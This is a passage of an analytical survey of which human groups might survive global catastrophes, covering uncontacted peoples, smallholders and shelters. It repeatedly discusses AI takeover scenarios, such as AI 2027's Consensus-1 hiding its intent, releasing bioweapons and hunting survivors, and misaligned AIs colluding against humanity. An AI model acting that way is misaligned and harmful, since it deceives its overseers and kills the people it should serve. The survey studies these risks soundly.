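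Critics of the study replied that an AI could take control first and do any killing later. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that gained control with a similar show of force would have no deadline for killing people. It could disarm them, track them, or make some of them kill others. It could also keep its human maintainers alive until it had machines to replace them, so it wouldn't need to run without people when it took over.

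This is a good objection to the idea that extinction would have to be sudden, though it doesn't show that an AI in control would want to kill everyone. If the extermination were slower, people who depended on the AI for food, money or work would be easy to find, while a community it had never registered might be among the last it found.

The ending of *AI 2027* follows this pattern. Consensus-1 already has governments and the media under its influence, and it delays its betrayal until it is very sure of winning. It then releases biological weapons in major cities, and most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines, who would have some of the best chances of surviving most other catastrophes.

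The scenario describes the killing of the survivors in half a sentence and doesn't explain how a drone would find a submarine. But Consensus-1 would start the search with its robot economy already occupying large parts of the ocean. By the end of 2028, the industrial zones were producing a million robots a month. Even if output never grew, they would have built another 18 million by the middle of 2030. If the first attack killed 99.9% of people, there would be more than two of these robots for each of the 8 million survivors.

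Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that such a clean victory is unlikely. He objects that in the AI 2027 scenario the leading AI becomes enormously more powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve, although the scenario also expects cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. In his view, if the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in buildings.

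Buterin roughly estimates that cleaner air might reduce transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection and quarantine by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these would reduce it by a factor of 18. A person with measles infects perhaps 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so measles would barely spread or would die out. An engineered disease might be worse, but sensors that detected unfamiliar pathogens would make it harder to spread one unnoticed.

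Buterin doesn't expect people to come through such a war unharmed. The hope is that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. The defences also depend on three conditions:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and the leading AI doesn't control them all.
- The leading AI can't hack every country's or city's defences and disable them at once.
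- It doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

If these conditions held, many of the survivors would live in towns rather than bunkers. The towns would have filtered air, good sensors and defences against drones, and they might keep much of their industry. Remote herders would have none of that equipment.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) concedes that reality would probably be less tidy than the AI 2027 scenario and might involve "a messy war", but asks who would build the defences if every superintelligence were misaligned. Abram Demski adds in the comments that the leading AIs could fail to produce whatever would stop them, or could produce poor versions of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people would prepare in time, given how little they invested in defences after Covid-19.

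Even a friendly AI might arrive too late. Kokotajlo fears that a friendly AI six months behind the leader would lose. Another commenter, Tom Davidson, is less worried about a six-month lag, because building physical infrastructure and carrying out a takeover would both take years.

Survival would depend heavily on whether a capable AI was still helping people. Without that help, hiding would mostly delay death. A hostile AI with factories on every continent could search for decades, while a bunker stays in one place and its food runs out. Hiding would make much more sense if the hostile AI was running out of power or fighting a rival, because survivors might then outlast it.

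### An AI that fails partway

If people or a rival AI stopped an AI partway through its attack, or if its power stations failed, many more people might be alive than if it had finished. Nothing would be hunting them, and their main problem would be getting supplies.

People might cause much of the damage themselves while trying to stop the AI. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three extreme responses to an AI that had spread around the world. One is to set off nuclear weapons in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that would damage electronics and power grids. The others are to shut down the global internet and to release specialised AI programs that would hunt the rogue one.

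Vermeer thinks none of these is likely to be reliable. The pulses could cripple the power grids people need while the AI kept working through shielded robots or restored itself from backups. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate, starting a nuclear war. An internet shutdown would be hard to achieve and would disrupt essential services everywhere, so even a successful defence could leave survivors with a network failure.

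*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026) begins with an imagined conflict between American and Chinese AIs. They can't directly harm humans, so they attack each other. Within hours they destroy each other and virtually all advanced technology, returning humanity to seventeenth-century conditions.

The comparison with the seventeenth century may be too hopeful. The world then fed only about half a billion people, and they had the ploughs, draught animals and skills to farm without machines. A world of 8 billion people that suddenly lost modern technology would have far too few of these, so most people could starve even though the AIs had killed nobody directly. Subsistence communities would have a large advantage. But the scattered survivors would include many engineers, mechanics and doctors, and no AI would be left to stop them from rebuilding.

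Rival AIs might also decide not to fight. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems secretly agree to be replaced by Consensus-1, which serves the interests of both. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, thinks several misaligned AIs would probably be motivated to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Another commenter suggested that one AI might get a larger share by siding with people against the others. Thane Ruthenis replied that people could not enforce such a deal or check that it was genuine.

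### When people are behind the catastrophe

An AI that turned against humanity might have no reason to protect anyone except helpers it still needed. People who start a catastrophe often want someone to survive, if only themselves, so they may protect a chosen group.

Critch and Tsimerman define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans and classify it by who intended to kill: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, individuals, or an AI. They illustrate each type with a story of how it might happen. The stories don't indicate how likely each type is, but they suggest how much the survivors could differ.

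In the story about states, governments program fleets of drones to retaliate whenever an enemy crosses certain lines. Each response sets off a larger one until the whole world is at war. The drones keep fighting while the people they were supposed to defend die. The safest places would be those that no army had a reason to attack or defend, though survivors might still have to avoid weapons that kept operating after their owners died.

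In the story about institutions, a robotics company is fighting its own government. It releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its employees, hoping to bargain for their safety. The bargaining fails and most people die within months. The most likely survivors are vaccinated staff with robots that can already mine, manufacture and build more robots. They might restore industry within years rather than centuries. Any other survivors would have to share the world with the people who released the disease.

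In another story, small groups want to destroy humanity. Some want revenge for past atrocities, while others want to end suffering or leave a fresh start for AI. They practise in realistic simulations until their plan works. Since they want everyone dead, they have no reason to protect any population, so survival would depend on what they had overlooked.

In the story about AI itself, two allied systems take over the internet and many of the world's robots. A minority of people, but more than a few percent, accept the AIs as their new government. A world war follows, and the people who sided with the AIs win. Loyalty to the AIs matters more for survival in this story than remoteness or farming skill. The survivors lead pleasant lives until the AIs have built an economy that doesn't need people. The AIs then use the survivors and the rest of the living world as fuel and building material.

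### Which course favours which group

The table compares the prospects of a typical person in each group, regardless of the group's size. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above. A vaccine or weapon that protected only one side could change them.

| Course of events | Subsistence communities | Sheltered groups | Scattered survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Good if already isolated; otherwise poor | Good if sealed before infection | Poor odds of escape, but plentiful leftovers |
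| Nuclear war | Good far from targets until harvests fail | Good away from targets while food lasts | Poor in targeted countries; better elsewhere |
| Failure of power and supply networks | Best, especially if they buy little | Good while stores last | Nearly all escape at first, then compete for food |
| Heating or industrial transformation | Poor once the local climate or land is lost | Temporary protection unless self-sufficient | Poor; somewhat better at high latitudes if heating is limited |
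| Deliberate pursuit | Uncertain; best if the AI overlooks them | Poor once the AI finds the shelter | Poor under AI control; better where local defences hold |
| AI fails or another AI destroys it | Best if their land is undamaged | Good if they can produce food afterwards | Mixed: many people and skills, but little working industry |

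## Remote subsistence communities

The term "subsistence communities" can cover both a few thousand people hiding in the Amazon and more than a billion small farmers. The two differ in how much they buy and in how easily a disease could reach them, but writers on catastrophe often treat them as a single group.

### Who they are and where they live

Uncontacted peoples know that outsiders exist but avoid them and have no lasting relationship with them. The most recent worldwide count, in *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) by the Indigenous rights campaign group Survival International, lists at least 196 such peoples. The group's count in 2000 was about 70. Most of the increase comes from better monitoring and from loggers and miners pushing into the forests, so it doesn't mean these populations are growing.

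Brazil has 124 of the groups, Peru 28, Colombia 18 and Bolivia 13. A few live in Venezuela, Ecuador, Paraguay, India, Indonesia and Indonesian-ruled West Papua. The largest are the Mashco Piro of Peru, with about 750 people, and the uncontacted part of the Hongana Manyawa on the Indonesian island of Halmahera, with about 500. Some groups have only a handful of people left. If the average were 50 people per group, the total would be about 10,000, which is also the figure one of the forecasting teams used.

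Recently contacted peoples live in much the same places, but most have already been through the epidemics that contact brings. After government agents contacted the Matis of Brazil in the 1970s, their population fell to 87. It is now around 500.

A much larger population, including desert herders, islanders supplied by ship, and people in forest villages with a clinic, lives far from cities but trades with them. There is no standard count because there is no agreed distance at which a community counts as remote. The Sahara alone has two million people, which suggests that the total is at least in the millions.

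Smallholders are far more numerous still. In *The State of Food and Agriculture 2025*, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimates that the world has 571 million farms, about 85% of them smaller than two hectares. India has 29% of all farms, China 26% and sub-Saharan Africa about 16%.

Rodriguez bases the estimate of 1 to 2 billion subsistence farmers partly on an older FAO figure. FAO's *The economic lives of smallholder farmers* reports that about two-thirds of the 3 billion rural people in developing countries, or roughly 2 billion, live in some 475 million small farm households. But many of these households also earn money in other ways, and a family that sells coffee and buys rice depends on trade for its food. The estimate is therefore better read as the number of people living on small farms than as the number who could feed themselves without trade.

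Some subsistence farmers come close to self-sufficiency. In a sample from Mozambique, the development-finance group CGAP found that smallholder families ate more of their produce than they sold, and many sold nothing all year. Rodriguez assumes that at least 10% of subsistence farmers would still have the skills and supplies to carry on without global systems. After a catastrophe that killed half of humanity, that would be more than 50 million people (10% of 1 billion subsistence farmers, halved). Rodriguez intends the 10% as a cautious figure, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement.

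Most smallholders don't live in remote places. More than half of the world's farms are in India and China, two densely populated countries with nuclear weapons. In a pandemic, bus passengers would spread the disease to most villages there.

### What distance protects them from

North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, is about the size of Manhattan. Its inhabitants, whom outsiders call the Sentinelese, have driven off visitors for at least 140 years. The tsunami of December 2004 killed almost 230,000 people in 14 countries, and the island was one of the first places it struck. When an Indian Coast Guard helicopter flew over two days later, the crew saw no sign of harm, and a man on the beach aimed an arrow at them. The crew couldn't rule out deaths from the air, but the community plainly hadn't needed rescuing.

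A global blackout would trouble such people even less. It might help them, since logging threatens 64% of uncontacted groups and mining 41%, according to Survival International. The organization says more than 90 groups could disappear within ten years if present trends continue. Daniel Aristizabal, secretary of an international working group on isolated peoples, told Mongabay (*Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples*, 2025) that he lacked the information to endorse that forecast, but he agreed that the danger is serious.

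Satellite images give some independent support for the worry. In *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016) measured the forest clearings of eight isolated South American groups over 10 to 14 years and estimated their populations at roughly nine people per cleared hectare. Only one group, with about 400 people, was growing substantially. The other seven had fewer than 120 people each and showed no sizeable growth. Some people may have moved away or given up gardening, which would make a group look smaller than it is, but the researchers doubt this changes the overall result.

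A collapse of world trade would remove most of the demand for Amazonian timber, gold and beef. Armed and hungry refugees might then take the loggers' place, particularly along rivers.

A single disaster could also threaten nearly all of the groups, because 187 of the 196 live in the Amazon. A drought or fire might ruin much of the forest, or an AI might clear it for solar panels.

### Disease after contact

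In 1973 a group of Cinta Larga people in western Brazil followed the sound of a plane to a settlers' town and camped across the river. Of the 69 who went, 38 died of disease. The survivors carried the infection home, where it killed many more. Survival International estimates that disease and violence killed 80% of the Cinta Larga during the 1970s.

*Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) has the best statistics on such epidemics, drawn from records of 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. The median epidemic struck a population of 180 and killed 32 people, or 18%, within a year. Death rates averaged 25% and ranged from under 1% to 97%. Measles, influenza and malaria caused three-quarters of the outbreaks.

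These rates are lower than the losses usually given in accounts of contact, because those losses accumulate over several epidemics. Six epidemics that each killed a quarter of the people would leave about 18% of the original population, ignoring births (0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18). Such losses can take years or decades. *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil*, a paper on Indigenous responses to Covid-19, reports that the Nambikwara lost 90% of their population in eight years and the Munduruku lost 93% in 81 years.

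Death rates fall as time passes after peaceful contact. Walker and colleagues fitted the curve

yearly death rate = 0.26 × e^(−0.036t),

where *t* is the number of years since contact. It gives 26% at contact, 13% after 20 years and under 1% after a century. The curve accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, so it says little about any particular village.

Experts still disagree about why the first epidemics are so deadly. Isolated Amazonian populations have little genetic variety, which may weaken their defences. Nobody has had the disease in childhood either, so everyone falls ill at once and nobody is well enough to fetch food or look after children. The researchers think the rapid improvement over time suggests that immunity and care play a large role, although their data can't test the genetic explanation.

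Hill's fieldwork suggests that care after contact can prevent many deaths. Missionaries looked after the newly contacted Yora of Peru for up to six months, then went on leave, and dozens of people died within a few weeks. In Paraguay, where outsiders gave antibiotics and food to a band of 25 Ache, only one died. Survival International is much less hopeful about planned contact, citing a 1981 Brazilian expedition to the Arara that had doctors, nurses and a helicopter but still could not prevent deaths. After a collapse there would be no such expeditions, so the disagreement would hardly matter. The 2015 paper's prediction of 10% mortality for a new contact would be too optimistic, because it reflects a period with clinics and vaccinated visitors.

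If nobody had immunity to an engineered pathogen, isolated peoples would have no special disadvantage, and their distance from everyone else would be a large advantage. They are especially vulnerable, however, to ordinary diseases, which refugees from a failed city might carry without feeling ill.

### Closing the border

Some communities have kept a pandemic out deliberately. In November 1918 a ship from New Zealand brought influenza to Western Samoa, and about a fifth of the population died. In neighbouring American Samoa, the US naval governor, John Poyer, had learned of the pandemic by radio and quarantined arriving ships, while Samoans patrolled the shore to turn back boats. American Samoa recorded no deaths from the disease.

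It helped that the islanders had been warned, could watch their sea border, and could feed themselves while few ships came. A forest village with paths in every direction would find it harder to keep disease out. Walker and colleagues point out that disease can pass along a chain of neighbours to people who have never met an outsider. Isolated groups also raid nearby villages for metal tools, and after a pandemic they might be tempted to search empty villages for axes.

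Chains of infection do break, though. Only three of the 117 epidemics had clearly spread across several societies, all in the Upper Xingu region of Brazil, where ten peoples lived near one another. In a small population, a disease such as measles soon runs out of people to infect and disappears. It needs a town of roughly 250,000 to keep circulating without being reintroduced.

If no connected population of that size remained, measles might die out. Malaria could persist because mosquitoes carry it, and tuberculosis could persist because it can lie dormant in one person for decades.

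Isolated communities have to stay isolated, however, because they don't develop immunity to outside diseases. The Sentinelese still live in isolation on North Sentinel, one of the Andaman Islands, but other Andaman peoples fared much worse. The Great Andamanese numbered almost 7,000 when the British colonised their islands in the 1850s, and about 50 remain. The Jangil have died out. Violence contributed to those losses, so the Sentinelese may have survived as much by avoiding attacks from outsiders as by avoiding their diseases.

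### What they would still miss

Small farmers would keep most of their seed supply if every seed company disappeared. *Seed systems smallholder farmers use* (McGuire and Sperling, 2016) analysed 9,660 records covering 40 crops in six countries, and found that farmers got 90% of their seed from informal sources, such as their own stores, neighbours and local markets.

But about half of that informal seed, or 46% of all seed (0.902 × 0.509), came from local markets. McGuire and Sperling also found that farmers paid cash for 55% of all seed. Barter could replace the cash if traders still travelled and somebody nearby had a surplus. A village that closed its road to keep out a disease would also cut off much of next year's seed.

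Many small farms have little margin for error. FAO reports that smallholders make up a disproportionate share of the 2.3 billion people who had trouble getting enough food in 2023. Some already deplete their soil by planting every year without replacing its nutrients. A farmer who depends on bought fertiliser or a diesel pump might get through the first season after a collapse but fail in the third.

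Remote communities can also depend on outside medicine. *Fifty years of primary health care in the rainforest* (Eersel, Vreden and colleagues, 2018) reports that Indigenous communities in the remote interior of Suriname have had Western primary health care for about fifty years. If the drugs stopped coming, people there would keep their food supply but lose treatment for illnesses such as malaria and pneumonia. The deaths among the Yora show how quickly a lack of treatment can matter, though the Yora were newly contacted and therefore much more vulnerable.

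The dead would leave behind plenty of steel tools, which would last longer than medicines. Most uncontacted peoples already have some metal, which they trade for, steal or find on beaches. A few apparently have almost none. Scientific American's *The Race to Save Colombia's Uncontacted Tribes from Outsiders* describes a group that fells trees with stone axes and cuts food with bamboo knives.

Stored tools would not make up for a changed climate. The Sentinelese lived through a wave that was over in hours, but people who depend on one forest or one monsoon can't wait out a decade without normal seasons. Rodriguez cites models in which a war between the United States and Russia cools the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30°C and the Southern Hemisphere by 5 to 10°C. India and China, which have most of the world's small farms, are in the Northern Hemisphere. Even the smaller drop could kill tropical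 plants that have never been exposed to frost and, as a result, the animals that people hunt.

### What they could build without help

A Cinta Larga woman named Ngu Surira took her two small sons deeper into the forest after disease killed her husband and most of her companions in 1973. She reopened old gardens, taught herself to hunt with a bow and raised the boys alone for more than two decades. Then loggers arrived, the family moved to a village, and the younger son died of flu.

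Very few city dwellers could have done what she did. Her story also shows that bare survival is far from recovery, since three people can stay alive for decades without founding a population.

From the first day, a whole community could build houses, plant gardens, and make traps, fish poisons and plant remedies. Coastal and river peoples who build their own boats could fish and keep in touch with their neighbours. The community's members would also still have their families, their customs and people whose authority everyone accepts, which strangers in a ruined city would have to create from nothing.

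They could also grow quickly under good conditions. Walker and colleagues report that Amazonian populations which survived contact began to grow at nearly 4% a year within a decade, fast enough to double in about 18 years. Epidemics had mostly killed infants and old people, leaving many adults of childbearing age. Growth would probably be slower without modern medicine. Small groups can also lose skills when their old people die. Bina Matis, who lived through his people's first contact, told Survival International that they no longer had shamans.

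What a community could rebuild depends on what it already practises. Uncontacted peoples have no writing and, as far as anyone knows, don't smelt metal. People can use a steel axe without knowing how to get iron out of rock. A farming district in India or Ethiopia is much better placed, because it has people who can read, smiths who work scrap iron and mechanics who keep old engines going. Even there, few people have ever smelted ore, and most of the engines would stop when the fuel ran out.

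### Whether they are humanity's insurance

In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2015) asked whether refuges were worth building. One reason he gave for doubt is that isolated peoples already serve the purpose to some extent. They are relatively safe from diseases that spread through a connected world, and they can live without modern technology. He thought it would be very hard for a catastrophe to kill all of them at once.

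But he considered only catastrophes in which a refuge could help. He put runaway AI in a separate category, "overkill", because he thought such a powerful hostile force would have little trouble destroying any survivors. So his argument applies to a pandemic that an AI released before it failed, but not to an AI that continues to seek out and kill survivors.

Survival International describes the isolation of uncontacted peoples as a deliberate and continuing choice to reject outside society. If that is right, people who have spent generations avoiding industrial society may not want to recreate it. Wamaxuá Awá, who left the forest in Brazil in 2009, said he would tell his uncontacted relatives to stay where they were.

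Walker and colleagues interviewed people after contact and reached nearly the opposite view. They report that everyone agreed fear of extermination and slavery was the main reason for staying hidden, and that people wanted trade, above all for steel machetes and axes. The researchers favour well-organised contact and Survival International campaigns against it, so each has a stake in the answer. People who have accepted contact may also differ from those who still refuse it. SAPIENS's *North Sentinel Island and the Right to Be Left Alone* makes the more basic point that nobody can learn what the Sentinelese want from the way they treat trespassers. Finding out would require talking to them, which would put them at risk.

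Both accounts could be largely true. Someone can want a steel axe without wanting a steelworks or any contact with the people who make axes. After a catastrophe there would be less reason to hide, but also nobody left to supply new axes, and a shortage might eventually lead people to work out how to make their own. That would take many generations, and the descendants of people alive today may not share their wishes. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that uncontacted peoples would set about rebuilding industry, but a weak reason to think their descendants never would.

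This objection applies much less to smallholders, many of whom already use phones, engines and schools and would presumably want them back. There are also far more of them. If 100 million smallholders could feed themselves without trade, a catastrophe could kill 99.99% of those people and still leave 10,000, about as many as all the world's uncontacted peoples together. Uncontacted peoples are most valuable as insurance in a narrower case, where a disease reaches every market town but not the deep forest.

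If an AI remained in control and tolerated only harmless people, having no wish for industry would itself be a protection.

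## People in bunkers, submarines and other shelters

Sheltered groups have nearly the opposite strengths to remote villagers. A sheltered group may include engineers and doctors, and some groups have tools, seeds and a library, but they live on stored food and few of their members have grown their own.

### Who has a shelter now

Most of the figures in this table come from Beckstead's 2015 survey of shelters, so several are more than a decade old. The skills entries are inferences based on who would be inside.

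| Shelter | People | Supplies | Likely skills | Men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss communal shelters | About 8.6 million | 4.5 months | Those of a whole country | Balanced |
| US government bunkers | Secret | Secret | Command, communications, maintenance | Unknown |
| Radius Engineering private shelters | About 10,000 in all | 6 months to 5 years | Whatever the owners happen to know | Probably balanced where families own them |
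| Vivos private shelters | 6,000 planned | 1 year | Whatever the buyers happen to know | Probably balanced |
| US nuclear submarines | Over 100 on each of 59 boats | Over 90 days | Reactors, machinery, navigation | Nearly all men in 2014 |
| Antarctic stations in winter | Roughly 1,000 in all | Until the next summer's deliveries | Science, repairs, some medicine | Mixed, usually with more men |

Switzerland and Finland are unusual in having shelters for their whole populations. A 1978 Swiss law requires each residential building to have a fallout shelter, or its owner to pay a fee. *The four pillars*, a proposal for defending against engineered diseases, estimates that the two countries' shelters could house about 0.2% of the world's people while food lasted. That is about 16 million people, twice as many as would be alive after a catastrophe that killed 99.9% of humanity. The people sheltered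 would include farmers, nurses, mechanics and children, a mix found in hardly any other shelter.

Government bunkers have the narrower purpose of keeping a chain of command alive after a nuclear strike. At least nine countries have them. The known American ones include Cheyenne Mountain, Mount Weather and Raven Rock. There may be others, since Congress had a secret bunker under a hotel in West Virginia until a journalist exposed it in 1992. Beckstead doubts that officials would have time to reach them once missiles were on the way. He also notes that Mount Weather was originally all-male, which would be a serious problem if its occupants had to found a new population.

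Private shelters vary widely. In *Apocalypse now?*, Baxter visits Atlas Survival Shelters, Ron Hubbard's Texas company, which sells anything from a $20,000 steel tunnel to bunkers with cinemas and shooting ranges. The expensive ones have sealed air systems that provide 30 days of filtered air. That is long enough for fallout to lose most of its radioactivity, but a pandemic could easily last longer. The shelter company Vivos planned to store frozen sperm and eggs to help repopulate the Earth, but survivors could use the eggs only if they still had a working fertility clinic.

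Unlike everyone else in the table, submarine crews and winter staff in Antarctica are already inside when the disaster happens, so they need no warning. But a submarine's food runs out long before its reactor fuel, and the crew would then have to land somewhere. An Antarctic crew can't grow crops outdoors and would be stranded if the summer ship never came. Submarines also had few women. The US Navy planned to send its first women to attack submarines in 2015, though some other navies had accepted women since the 1980s.

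### What AI developers and billionaires have built

The best-documented billionaire's shelter is Mark Zuckerberg's, on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, though its size is disputed. The BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?* gives about 5,000 square feet, but Hubbard, who says he designed the shelter, told Baxter that it covers about 2,000. The BBC also cites a report that it would have its own energy and food supplies, and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ mentions what seem to be blast-resistant doors and an escape hatch. Hubbard told Baxter that the plans label it a storm shelter, and Zuckerberg denies that it is a doomsday bunker and compares it to a basement. None of these accounts links it to AI, and work on the estate reportedly began as early as 2014.

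Other well-known cases involve only supplies, land or rejected plans. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, listed guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and a piece of land in California in a 2016 interview quoted in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Harrison Dupré, 2025). Peter Thiel owns property in New Zealand, but the local council rejected his plan for a bunker-like lodge there in 2022. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, has claimed that about half of the super-wealthy have some kind of "apocalypse insurance", but this is only his impression and includes holiday homes.

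In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches human abilities in all areas. According to Fortune (2025), which draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, Sutskever thought the scientists would need protection from people, because governments everywhere would want the technology. Sutskever later left the company, and there is no sign that anyone built the bunker.

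Rob Price of Business Insider interviewed an AI safety researcher, under the pseudonym Henry, who thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will threaten everyone's survival within a few years. Huxiu's *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026) reprints the article in Chinese. Henry's shelter design is a pressurised grow tent with several filters on the air intake and three years of food, all for under $10,000. Accounts differ on whether it exists. According to Huxiu's summary, he put up the tent and then turned to land in California for something more permanent, but Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?* mentions only a wish to build one. The Holistic News article also reports that an entrepreneur, Ulrik Horn, has taken advance orders for ready-made shelters at $39,000 each.

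In September 2026, The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees were looking for remote properties to use as private refuges, but it described no finished shelter. It also described a more ambitious plan, revealed in court filings after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Foundations linked to FTX had discussed buying the Pacific island nation of Nauru and building bunkers there in case of an event that killed between 50% and 99.99% of humanity, but they never did so.

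### How a filtered room keeps out disease

Henry's tent and Horn's shelters work the same way. A fan pulls outside air through filters and blows it into the room, which keeps the pressure inside slightly higher than outside. Clean air then flows out through any small leak, which keeps dirty air from getting in.

The usual filter is a HEPA filter, a mat of fine fibres. Large particles can't follow the air around the fibres, so they hit them. Very small ones jitter and drift into the fibres by chance. Particles of about 0.3 micrometres are the hardest to catch. A commenter on *Last line of defense* explains that the usual rating of 99.97% applies to that worst size. The filter therefore catches more than 99.97% of bare viruses, which are smaller.

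Horn wanted far more protection than one filter gives. In *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as USD10 000* (2024), he designs for mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life, so immune systems might fail to recognise them, and they might spread through soil and dust as well as between people. His calculation goes as follows:

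1. Four people need at most 160 cubic metres of air a day between them, or about 58,000 a year, which he rounds up to 100,000.
2. The dirtiest air on record, from dust storms, holds about 10 million live microbes per cubic metre. A trillion (10¹²) would therefore reach the filters in a year.
3. To keep the chance of even one getting through at 1% or less, the filters must pass fewer than one in 10¹⁴.

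Horn proposes to reach that figure by putting filters in series. If each one passes one particle in 2,000, two should pass one in 4 million, and five should be more than enough. Tests at Los Alamos partly support this. Filters for plutonium dust, placed in series, passed one particle in 10¹² on average and one in 10¹⁰ at worst, so Horn's confidence about 10¹⁴ is an extrapolation. At the worst rate, about 100 microbes a year would get into his shelter. An ordinary pandemic virus spreads mainly from person to person, so keeping it out would take far less filtering.

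Wind is the main threat to a shelter's internal pressure. *Surviving mirror life*, a manual on converting ordinary buildings, suggests that most houses would be safe at about 25 pascals above the outside pressure. But Horn calculates that gusts can exert more than 100 pascals in most places, so he would put the tent inside a garage or barn. The tent would also be much easier to pressurise than a house. The manual, whose author has tested thousands of buildings, reports that the average older house in the northeastern United States leaks about 4,000 cubic feet of air a minute at 50 pascals.

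Critics of the design worry less about the filters than about power, upkeep and testing. A power cut ends the pressure. Gaskets leak, batteries age in storage, and spare parts run out when no factory is making them. It would also be hard to prove that a shelter worked, because people carry so many bacteria of their own that nobody could easily detect one from outside. Horn addresses some of these problems with measures such as backup power and tear-resistant fabric, but he admits that food and water are not completely solved. Trips outside are another weak point, since the best suit he found lets in about one particle in 50,000. *The four pillars* says staying inside isn't a viable long-term strategy, because somebody has to go out for food, power and clean water.

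### The case for purpose-built refuges

Hardly any of these places exist to restart civilization. Beckstead discusses three authors who wanted some that would.

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2008 that a disaster might leave humanity just above or just below the number of people it needs to survive. If so, a small refuge could prevent extinction. Hanson thought it should hold hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers with their own tools. A hundred people can't run an industrial society, so modern machines would soon break down and most books would describe things nobody could do.

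Jason Matheny had made a related proposal in 2007, arguing that a refuge on Earth would probably be more cost-effective than one in space. Matheny knew of no refuge that was remote, self-sufficient and permanently occupied. Even if 100 survivors took thousands of years to repopulate the planet, Matheny argued, that would be a small setback compared with extinction. In 2014, Karim Jebari drew on an engineering practice. Because engineers can't foresee every accident, they add barriers that stop many kinds of failure from spreading. Jebari thought sealed underground refuges, always staffed, could do this for humanity.

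The case for all three proposals depends on how much weight one gives to future generations. *Bioweapons shelter project launch*, an announcement of a later project, puts the price of a refuge in the hundreds of millions of dollars. At $300 million, a refuge for 100 people would cost $3 million per person, which is a poor way to save lives unless those people have a real chance of becoming the ancestors of all later generations.

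### Beckstead's three conditions

Beckstead replied that a refuge is a bet on three things:

- a global catastrophe happens;
- the people in the refuge survive its first effects;
- they have advantages that let them help civilization recover when people outside could not do it alone.

He left aside how likely catastrophes are and found that very few would meet the other two conditions. Earthquakes and hurricanes, which Hanson had included, do too little damage, because physical limits keep them from becoming global disasters. A hostile force as powerful as a runaway AI or an alien invasion would destroy the refuge too. Climate change lasts too long, so the occupants would come out into the same ruined environment as everyone else.

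That left two disasters in which a refuge might hold the only survivors. One was the cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon with a casing that turns into long-lived radioactive dust. The radioactive cobalt has a half-life of about five years, so people in a shelter with five years of food would come out when about half the cobalt remained. But nobody is known to have built such a bomb, and researchers have doubted that the dust could spread evenly enough to kill everyone.

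The other was a pandemic designed to kill all humans. Beckstead thought this would take a special effort, such as flying crop dusters over uncontacted peoples. He found it more plausible that isolated peoples would survive too, and that only people in the refuge would be in a position to rebuild advanced technology. That could be important if industry arose from a rare mix of cultural habits, as the economic historian Joel Mokyr has argued. But if he is right, people who knew modern science might still fail to rebuild industry.

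In a food crisis or a social collapse, many people outside the refuge would survive too, so it would have to offer something they lacked. Its food supplies would be small compared with the grain stores and livestock outside, and its farming skills would probably add little because many farmers would survive. Beckstead saw two possible advantages. A secret refuge might avoid having to share its food or fight over it, although an armed group in a grain elevator could do the same. A refuge's members would also already be organised, with skills and supplies in one place, while other survivors were still looking for one another.

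Beckstead concluded that refuges were very unlikely to hold the only survivors of a period of destruction, and somewhat unlikely to be crucial after a food crisis or collapse. He guessed that money would do more good preventing pandemics and nuclear war, or spreading useful skills and food stocks more widely. Most of this is persuasive, but his answer to Jebari is weaker. He expects unforeseen disasters to resemble the ones on his list, but Jebari wanted a barrier because the list might be incomplete.

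### When an AI would not destroy the refuge

Beckstead gives his judgment about runaway AI in only a couple of sentences, and it assumes the AI is hostile, still running and able to reach survivors. If all of that is true, he is probably right, because the AI could easily find many shelters from building permits, delivery records and customer lists, even before sending drones to search.

The judgment doesn't hold if the AI stops working early, for instance because its own pathogen has killed the workers who kept its power on. The people in a sealed refuge would then face a pandemic that nobody was directing. This might even be the strongest case for a refuge that anyone has described, because an AI, unlike most human attackers, might have deliberately infected isolated peoples before it failed.

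How long people would have to stay in their shelters depends on how long the AI could keep running. If backup generators kept it running for two months, a submarine's food supply would outlast it. If it had solar panels and robots to repair them, no food supply would be large enough.

If an AI stayed in power but tolerated harmless people, it would have most reason to stop those who could bring back advanced technology, and a refuge needs such people to satisfy Beckstead's third condition. A refuge of Hanson's foragers would be safer from the AI, but it would add little because foragers already exist.

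### Coming out

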